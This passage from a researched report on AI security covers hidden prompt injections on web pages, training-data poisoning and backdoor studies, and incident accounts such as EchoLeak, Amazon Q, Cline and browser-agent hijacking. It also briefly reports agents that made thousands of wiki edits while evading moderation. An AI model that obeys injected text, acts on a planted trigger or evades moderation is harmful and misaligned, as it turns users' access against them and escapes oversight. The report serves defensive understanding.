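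Training against more attacks doesn't necessarily help, though. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on the successful attacks from each of two automated tools. The tool that found 7,132 attacks produced a weaker defence than the one that found 4,282. Against new attacks, the model trained with the first tool failed in up to 19 of 40 hard cases, and the model trained with the second failed in up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words. Forty cases on a small model are weak evidence, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four tests.

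This progress does not refute the NCSC's argument. If an attacker reached 10,000 agents and Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% rate applied to them, about 240 would follow the attacker's instructions, whereas a correctly written parameterised query would block every SQL injection attempt.

### Hidden instructions on the open web

One of the first large-scale searches for prompt injections outside the laboratory found that they are rare and that most weren't written to steal anything. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive of October 2025 for nearly 4,000 suspicious phrases. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Cases from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the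 total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

An injection can have more than one purpose, so these categories overlap:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 |
| Override its instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
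| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

About 80% of the injections were in content from the site's own operator. Many of these are closer to a warning to keep out than to an attack, although the technique is the same. People reading the pages would have missed about 87% of the injections, which were in places such as page metadata or in text too faint to see. The practice isn't especially new, since about two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection.

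Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. Each model summarised each page four times, receiving it in a different format each time. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's underlying code, which often shows that the text was hidden. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. The two closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials.

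Some of the low rates are misleading. In the most complete format, where only 0.2% of injections worked, about a quarter of the trials ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model flagged the injection and then followed it.

An injection counted as a success in these trials if, for example, the model produced random numbers instead of a summary. The models had no mailbox or bank account to misuse, so the 1.6% measures how often they followed injected instructions rather than how often this caused harm. The rate is much lower than in tests with purpose-built attacks because these trials used injections that people had already put on web pages, and most of those were crude.

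Google's April 2026 scan of the same public archive, *AI threats in the wild*, found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Most of the injections it found were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI visitors away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were mostly unsophisticated, and some were evidently experiments. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of the work.

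Other researchers have found attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for an agent to make a PayPal payment. The same wording appeared on several sites, which Forcepoint takes as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

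Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes twelve cases, including one page written to make an agent send $5,000 to the attacker and another written to make an agent delete a database. The most elaborate was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which contained 24 injections meant to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 calls such attacks "actively weaponized", but it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed AI ad reviewer. The most common category of attack, at 28.6%, was making a model produce irrelevant output.

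In a recent case, the injected prompts came from a large company rather than a scammer. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Chinese company's official command-line tool had returned error messages written for AI agents. The messages contained requests for the user's login name and email address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's own task and instructions. Alibaba Cloud said that it had meant to identify suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending such prompts. The developer who reported the messages supplied none of this information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Most of the technical detail comes from that developer's machine, and another user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the company's statement confirms that it sent such prompts. A defence that trusted text from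 known suppliers would not have blocked them.

| | Attempts | Successes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections | 81 of 5,200 laboratory trials | not measured |
| Google | 32% rise in malicious cases, no total | not measured | none reported |
| Unit 42 | 12 cases described | none confirmed against ad reviewers | none reported |
| Alibaba Cloud | prompts to at least one user's agent | no evidence of any | none known |

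The evidence of attempts is strong, but there is little evidence for or against actual harm. A web scan can count hidden instructions, but it can't show what happened to the agents that read them. An agent that recommends the wrong product because of a hidden instruction doesn't crash or raise an alarm, so its owner may never find out. Cases of injected agents misusing their tools become known one at a time. The public archive also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including private mailboxes, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would be more likely to put the instructions.

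## Poisoned training data

Web archives like the one that Khodayari and colleagues searched for hidden instructions also supply much of the text used to train language models. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore try to influence a model before anyone uses it. Training-data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. The effects of poisoned data stay in the model, whereas a prompt injection affects the model only while the injected text is in its input.

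### How a model learns a hidden behaviour

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand-written rules. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely.

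Suppose an unusual phrase appears in a few hundred training documents, always followed by nonsense. Training will make the model more likely to produce nonsense after that phrase, as it would with any other regular pattern. Because the phrase appears nowhere else, learning the pattern doesn't make the model worse at predicting other text. The model now has a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, here the phrase, appears in the input. Testing the model on ordinary questions won't reveal the backdoor.

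Ordinary use never revealed the fixed password in the security camera either, but once someone reported it, a programmer could find the line of code and delete it. A programmer can't remove a poisoned model's backdoor this way, because the program that runs the model works correctly and the backdoor consists of small adjustments spread across weights that the model also uses for everything else. The developer can train the model further and hope the backdoor fades, or find the poisoned documents and retrain from scratch without them, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

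### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total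 of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger. According to Anthropic, the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how improbable text is. A rise of 50 points means the text is noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 points at every model size.

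The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of what either the smallest or the largest model read:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| The same share as one token in | 29,000 | 619,000 |
| Documents needed if 0.0035% were always required | 250 | about 5,400 |

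When poisoning takes a constant number of documents, adding clean text doesn't protect a model. It may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more text takes it from more places where somebody could have planted 250 documents. If poisoning took a constant share of the data instead, large models would be safer because they train on more text. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of this length to poison the largest model.

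The number isn't perfectly constant across model sizes. In Anthropic's charts, 250 poisoned documents affected the smallest model later and less strongly than the three larger ones, while 500 affected all four almost identically. For this behaviour, 250 is probably close to the minimum.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

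The pretraining result is still far from a practical attack. Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it doesn't let an attacker steal anything. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that companies give a model before release. Their models were also small by current standards.

Models trained on far more text can have backdoors too. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released French-English models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, at least seven times as many as the largest model in the 250-document experiment. They added harmless poison to the training data of every model so that other researchers could study its effects. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a short Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, according to *Language-Switching Triggers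 Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

### Getting documents into the data

Two of the Turing Institute researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, wrote that it would be "relatively easy" to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles, The Independent reported. But the articles would still have to get past Wikipedia's editors and the developer's filters. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle for attackers, and therefore argues that the finding about how many documents an attack needs helps defenders more than attackers.

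Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely planted public comments on web pages are to reach training data. They simulated the comments on archived pages instead of posting any. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters of one openly published training set. Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 0.13% per page that a planted comment enters the training set.

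At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Their estimate leaves out bot defences that aren't visible in archived pages, and commercial developers may filter more strictly. But most of the pages an attacker would try have no comments, so the number of comments they would post is much smaller. A determined group could probably manage this, though it would be difficult.

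### Whether later training removes the backdoor

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example conversations and then usually train it to prefer some answers over others. If this later training on clean data reliably removed backdoors, poisoned web pages would matter much less.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that it doesn't always. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that work through a command line. The planted behaviour was to run a program of the attacker's choice, which is far more serious than gibberish. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once:

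| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that can occur in ordinary use | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard tests, averaging 58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size, so a developer would have no reason to suspect poisoning from those scores alone.

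But 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, in a single training run, and the success rate fell to 1.4%. They didn't test the more effective trigger at that level. Since all three models were trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. These results don't show that 250 documents are enough to plant a dangerous behaviour in an agent, but the success rate rose sharply with model size, so it can't be ruled out for much larger models.

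In other experiments, clean training did weaken or deactivate the planted behavior. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

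One possible reason for the conflict is that a preference for a brand can affect any conversation about cars, so later training has many chances to change it, whereas a behaviour tied to a trigger may never come up in clean data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor that preference training deactivated also had a trigger. In any case, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether later training worked.

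Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers addressed to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

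Their explanation is that every list in the first dataset had both the name and the task, so the model could not separate them. The added lists had the same task without the name, so the model could link German to Michael. In a more worrying version, the share of harmful or hostile answers under a particular instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. This complicates the finding about numbers, since the same poisoned examples can have no effect or a large one depending on the data around them. A company can therefore test a dataset by itself, find no effect, and still get a backdoor after mixing it with clean data.

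### Spam filters, a compiler and a compression library

Poisoning is older than language models. Many spam filters of the 2000s learned from each user's mail which words were signs of spam. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make one such filter, SpamBayes, useless by causing it to throw away legitimate mail. SpamBayes had the same weakness as language models, because it learned from text that strangers could supply. But it was much easier to repair, because it kept a table of words and scores that a person could read, and its owner could delete the bad messages and retrain it with little computation.

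In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that was harder to find. He altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When the altered compiler translated its own source code, it added both changes to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source code. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but every new copy would still contain the backdoor.

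Like Thompson's backdoor, a poisoned model's backdoor is in the product rather than in code that people normally review. Thompson's, however, was made of machine instructions, which an expert could read. The programmer David A. Wheeler later developed a systematic check, in which someone rebuilds the compiler with the help of a second, independent compiler and compares the results bit by bit. This works because the source code determines what the result should be. But two clean training runs that start from different random numbers produce different weights, so a difference between two models doesn't show that either was poisoned.

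Tampered software packages are the most recent of these related attacks. In 2024 an attacker who had spent about two years earning the trust of the XZ Utils maintainers put a backdoor into the project's compression library, which many Linux systems use. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to the library. Analysts could then read the malicious code, and Linux distributors returned to an earlier version.

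Developers of language models can check where their inputs come from, as software developers do. Hu and colleagues argue that the origin of the pretraining data is part of an agent's security. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers handle comments separately from the rest of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from different dates. These checks are harder than those for software because pretraining text comes from millions of websites, while a software package has a few known maintainers.

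The comparison with packages is closer when a company downloads a ready-made dataset or model. Either can carry a backdoor that makes a coding agent run malicious commands, as Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trained to betray*. The company can check that the download is exactly what the supplier published, but this won't show whether the supplier's data was clean.

### Scanning a finished model

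Inspecting the finished product carries over to AI much less well. In February, Microsoft (2026) released research towards a scanner for models whose weights are public. The scanner looks for fragments of memorised poisoned data in a model's output and for unusual patterns in how the model processes a trigger. According to the trade publication AI News, the method gives up formal guarantees so that it can handle the large number of models on public sites. A model that passes the scan may therefore still have a backdoor.

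*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, which finds inputs that resemble a trigger. For a model with a backdoor tied to a passage of Shakespeare, the method found inputs involving role-play as an archaic character. Those inputs didn't set off the backdoor, but an investigator would at least know where to look.

Some backdoors may be visible in a model's weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. But the two models were very small, the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In the French-English model, by contrast, the trigger's signal passes through the middle of the network in a form that tests for language don't detect. No general method for reading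 a model's hidden behaviours exists yet.

Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them, and AI News points out that the main option for a company whose model fails the scan is to discard it. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers have to commit themselves first and defenders can then inspect the data and the model. This is true, but it helps only if defenders can recognise the poisoning. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to assume that some poison will get through, and to check or restrict an agent's actions before they take effect.

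### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Google's Elie Bursztein reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to poison Gmail's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate.

There is less evidence of poisoning in language models. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI, whose 46,000 followers show that many people are interested in trying. Such groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI summary of the search engine DuckDuckGo. This doesn't show that anyone changed a model through its training data, because a search summary draws on pages that the system looks up at the time.

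There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a widely used language model through its pretraining data. Researchers planted and disclosed the known examples themselves. The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and even then the result may look like an ordinary model mistake. With XZ Utils, a half-second delay prompted an investigation that led to a specific piece of code, whereas an engineer who saw a language model produce a page of gibberish would probably just run it again.

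## Agents turned against their users

A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction gives its user a bad answer, which the user may notice and ignore. An agent that follows the same instruction may send an email, delete a file or install a program using its user's access. The mail server accepts the agent's request because it is valid and comes from the right account.

ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026), a warning based on research by the security company Zenity Labs, describes the risks of an Anthropic extension that lets its Claude model browse sites and fill in forms for the user. Because the extension stays logged in, Claude can reach the user's Google Drive, Slack messages and internal company tools under the user's identity. An attacker who can influence the model could therefore use that access without stealing a password.

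### Private data, outside text and a way out

Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. If the agent reads nothing from outside, a stranger can't give it instructions. If it has no private data, there is little to steal, and if it can't send anything out, the data stays where it is. But a useful office assistant usually has all three. An agent's ability to send data out can be easy to overlook, because even loading a picture from a website sends the site a request that can carry data.

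The trifecta describes what an attacker needs for theft. Sabotage requires only an agent that reads outside text and can change things. An agent that can delete files, for example, can do a lot of damage without access to any secrets.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. They called it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential details into an outgoing request, without the employee clicking on anything.

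*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public learned of it. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft found no evidence of real attacks. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but its only known use was the researchers' own demonstration on a real product.

Copilot had a filter for injected instructions, another filter that removed outside links from its answers, and a list of approved sites from which its app could load content. The researchers got past all three defences, only the first of which is specific to language models. Reddy and Gujral match parts of the attack to risks on OWASP's 2021 list for ordinary web applications, including broken access control and tricking a server into fetching an address the attacker chooses.

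Microsoft's changes reportedly included removing some links and images from incoming outside content and adding options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. These changes close particular routes of attack, but Copilot still has to read strangers' emails and company files to do its job.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack that researchers demonstrated soon afterward on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft in its own records. There is no public evidence of victims in this case either.

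### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 a hacker added instructions to the official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs as an extension inside a code editor, 404 Media reported in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The instructions, written in plain English, told the assistant to wipe the user's computer. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025).

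AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, says the malicious code shipped in version 1.84.0 but failed to wipe anything because of a syntax error. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater", so the error may have been deliberate. The intrusion still reached customers' machines, though it caused no known damage.

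Accounts differ on how the hacker got in. Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) says Amazon approved the hacker's proposed change without spotting the commands. AWS blames an access token (a kind of password for software) that had more permissions than it needed. Both accounts could be partly right if the proposal helped the hacker get the token. AWS's explanation deserves more weight because it had the internal records.

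AI contributed little to this break-in. A hacker who could add English instructions to the release could also have added ordinary destructive code. Using English probably helped mainly by hiding the attack, since a reviewer or virus scanner looking for dangerous commands might overlook a paragraph of prose.

AWS replaced the token, removed the malicious code and released a clean version. This fixed the cause of the intrusion but left the assistant vulnerable to hostile text. In October, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that the assistant could run some commands without confirmation when a user had it open a malicious file. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a more ordinary error in the same family of plugins that let them run commands from a malicious project once the user had agreed to trust it.

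### The Cline package

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, did reach users. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and that Claude could run commands while handling it. An attacker could give Claude instructions in a report's title alone. Claude's permissions on GitHub were limited, but its job shared temporary storage with another job that had the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

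The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. After he published the details on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong token.

According to Khan's *Clinejection*, someone wrote to Khan anonymously on 10 February, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had cancelled them all. But one token still worked, and on 17 February somebody used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users hadn't asked for.

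The altered version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, though the number of people who downloaded it may be lower. Cline's editor extension, which has many more users, was unaffected.

The official advisory, OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), rates the severity as low. That rating is reasonable for what the attacker installed but understates the danger, because the same token could have published malware.

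The attacker probably got in through prompt injection. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited it. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's publishing jobs from 31 January to 3 February, and considers the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in. Khan's test used a separate copy of the project.

Cline's repair is the most thorough of those described here. Cline removed the agent, stopped its publishing jobs from using the shared storage, and changed its publishing system so that it no longer depends on a stored token. This removed the cause, but Cline had to give up the feature. Khan had suggested the milder option of keeping the agent but letting it only read files and use the few GitHub commands it needed.

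### Browser agents

Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data, so a shopping site open in one tab can't read the bank account open in the next. An agent that operates the browser can read both tabs, as its user can.

Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. In four of them, hidden instructions on one page could make the agent fetch data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an earlier demonstration by the browser company Brave, in which hidden text on a page could make Perplexity's Comet browser fetch one-time passwords from the user's email when asked to summarise the page. The same-origin policy, which normally stops one site from reading another's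 data, still worked in these tests, but the agent gave the attacker a way around it.

An agent can also defeat a safeguard that relies on human approval. When an app requests access to an online account, the site usually shows the user an approval screen. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that injected text can make browser agents approve access that was not part of their task. It also cites an experiment in which researchers replayed the same agent action with broad credentials and with credentials limited to the task. The action succeeded only with the broad credentials. Limiting an agent's credentials can therefore prevent harm even after an attacker has fooled the model.

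Anthropic's Chrome extension shows how a fix can close one route of attack and leave others open. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* describes a flaw in the extension, which had more than 3 million users, that let a malicious website send prompts to Claude without a click. Anthropic patched it, and in May 2026 responded to a different flaw, ClaudeBleed, by restricting other browser extensions to starting a fixed set of tasks instead of sending any prompt.

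In July the company Manifold Security showed that this restriction wasn't enough. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that Claude's extension waits for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but doesn't check that a person made the click. Another extension can fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Constantin says any extension can do this, but The Hacker News (2026) specifies that the extension must be able to run a script on Claude's website. By default, the user still has to approve the task, but if they have told Claude to act without asking, it reads the data silently.

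The gap was still open eight versions after the May fix. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in five products, including Chrome, Edge and Claude's extension, so the problem is evidently not limited to Anthropic.

All of these browser cases are demonstrations, with no known victims. But *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools aimed at agents.

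### Poisoned memory

Some agents save notes about their users and past tasks and add them to the model's input in later sessions. An attacker who plants a false note through a malicious web page can influence the agent long after it has left that page. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis by the security company Forcepoint in which an agent saves hidden web text as fact and relies on it weeks later, during an unrelated task.

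Poisoned memory lasts longer than an ordinary prompt injection but is easier to remove than poisoned training data. An agent's notes are usually stored as text or database entries, so its owner can delete a false one without retraining the model. Finding the false note is harder, because when the agent misbehaves, the owner may have no reason to connect the problem with a page the agent read a month earlier. A record of where each note came from would make the false one easier to trace.

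### Old parts and new parts

| Case | Known effect on users | Older mistakes | What the AI system added |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | none | gaps in link filtering, too much trust in an approved service | instructions in an email could direct a search of private files |
| Amazon Q | instructions shipped but failed | token with excess permissions | an English instruction could serve as the destructive code |
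| Cline | about 4,000 downloads of an altered package | shared storage, surviving token, neglected report | a bug report's title could start commands |
| Claude in Chrome, July 2026 | none known | no check that a click was real | one click could start an agent with access to private accounts |

Plain language matters most in the EchoLeak and Cline cases. Before Cline added its agent, an outsider who wanted to run commands in its publishing system would normally have had to get code accepted or take over a developer's account. Afterwards, a sentence in a public form was enough. Connecting the agent to the form created a new way in, although the mistakes themselves were old. Khan writes that the attack's individual components "are not new" and that the danger comes from combining them.

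In the July flaw in Claude's extension, a forged click starts a task that Anthropic wrote. An ordinary check on the click's origin would fix this, but better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't, because the attacker writes no instructions. The mistake is old, but its consequences are worse because the click now starts a task that can read a mailbox.

### How researchers classify the flaws

Two surveys sort agent flaws by the part of the system where they arise, but they disagree about where prompt injection belongs. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers and divides an agent into four layers: perception, "brain", action and interaction. It puts prompt injection in perception because the attack changes what the model reads. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses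 in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and uses seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, with prompt injection in the layer that runs tools.

A defender who sees prompt injection as a problem of perception will probably buy a better filter first, while one who sees it as a problem of tools will look first at permissions. EchoLeak involved both, since the malicious text came in through an email and the harm came from an outgoing request.

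Hossain and colleagues found that 66% of the papers dealt with perception and only 4.7% with action, where mistakes can change the outside world, sometimes irreversibly. They attribute the imbalance partly to convenience, because researchers can test prompts without building a full agent. The 4.7% figure looks too low. It represents four papers, but the survey's table lists nine different papers under action, which would be about 11%, still far below the 66% for perception.

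Chu also sorts attacks by how long they take, from a single use of the model to several sessions or longer. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that persist across sessions, such as poisoned memory. The low attack rates that AI companies report may therefore understate the risk, since an agent could pass all of those benchmarks and still store a false note that causes harm a month later.

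Both surveys have limits as evidence. Chu categorized every paper without a second reviewer. Hossain and colleagues had a second reviewer check 15 of their 85 papers. The two reviewers agreed on the type of vulnerability 94% of the time, but their agreement doesn't show that the categories themselves are the right ones.

Chu goes further than Khan and argues that some threats to agents have no direct equivalent in traditional software security, partly because individually permitted actions can cause harm in combination. For example, an assistant may be allowed to read a confidential file and to open a web page, but opening the page after reading the file can leak the file's contents.

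This claim of novelty is too strong. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at MITRE, developed rules for military computers that stopped a program with access to secret data from writing to a less secret place. They were addressing the same problem, that actions permitted individually can be dangerous together. Delayed attacks also have precedents, including Ken Thompson's backdoored compiler. Agents make such combinations harder to foresee because the model chooses its actions as it goes, and a stranger's text can influence those choices.

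Chu also argues that a control in one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. Even if this is true, a control can limit damage without detecting anything. In the experiment with narrower credentials, the system blocked the action regardless of why the agent had attempted it. Hossain and colleagues likewise focus their list of open problems on containment.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents have also overstepped their limits with no attacker involved. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a German wiki over three months and evaded its moderation.

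"Malfunction" or "loss of control" describes this behaviour better than "vulnerability". The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability requires a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and here the unwanted behaviour came from the agents themselves. But if an agent had more access than its task needed, that access is still a security weakness, because an attacker could exploit it later.

The distinction matters most during an investigation. A security team that assumes there was an intruder may spend days looking for a stolen password or malicious web page that doesn't exist. Vulnerability catalogues could also miss such a case, since the wiki's software might have no flaw to list.

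## Familiar coding errors in AI products and AI-written code

AI products are mostly ordinary software. A program for building agents has login pages, file uploads and a database, and its programmers can make the same mistakes in these parts as the programmers of an online shop. Most recorded vulnerabilities in AI products are mistakes of this kind, and attackers can exploit them without sending any input to a language model.

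### More than 1,500 flaws, few of them attacked

Google's analysts tracked more than 1,500 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, as Mascellino reported at the end of September. That is roughly 3% of all CVEs published in the first eight months of the year. Just over half, 782, were in agent orchestration frameworks, which developers use to connect a model to tools and data. Another 212 were in the software that runs trained models and passes requests to them. Nearly a quarter of those involved either an interface that required no login or server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses.

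Google had confirmed attacks on only a handful of the 1,500, and had seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure. Garrity found 28 exploited flaws in AI systems such as model-building tools, agents and the gateways that route requests to models. Attackers tried ten of the 28 on VulnCheck's bait machines. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, since VulnCheck lists many more exploited flaws than Google does for software of every kind.

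Any total of "AI vulnerabilities" depends heavily on which products count as AI. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by the security company Trend Micro, 51.4% of the AI-related CVEs are in graphics chips, their drivers and related software, and most of these are memory corruption. Only 20.4% are in tools and applications built on language models, where the main flaws are code injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal, which lets a visitor reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to share. A count that includes graphics drivers is therefore a poor measure of the risks of language models. Trend Micro's categories overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

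### Langflow

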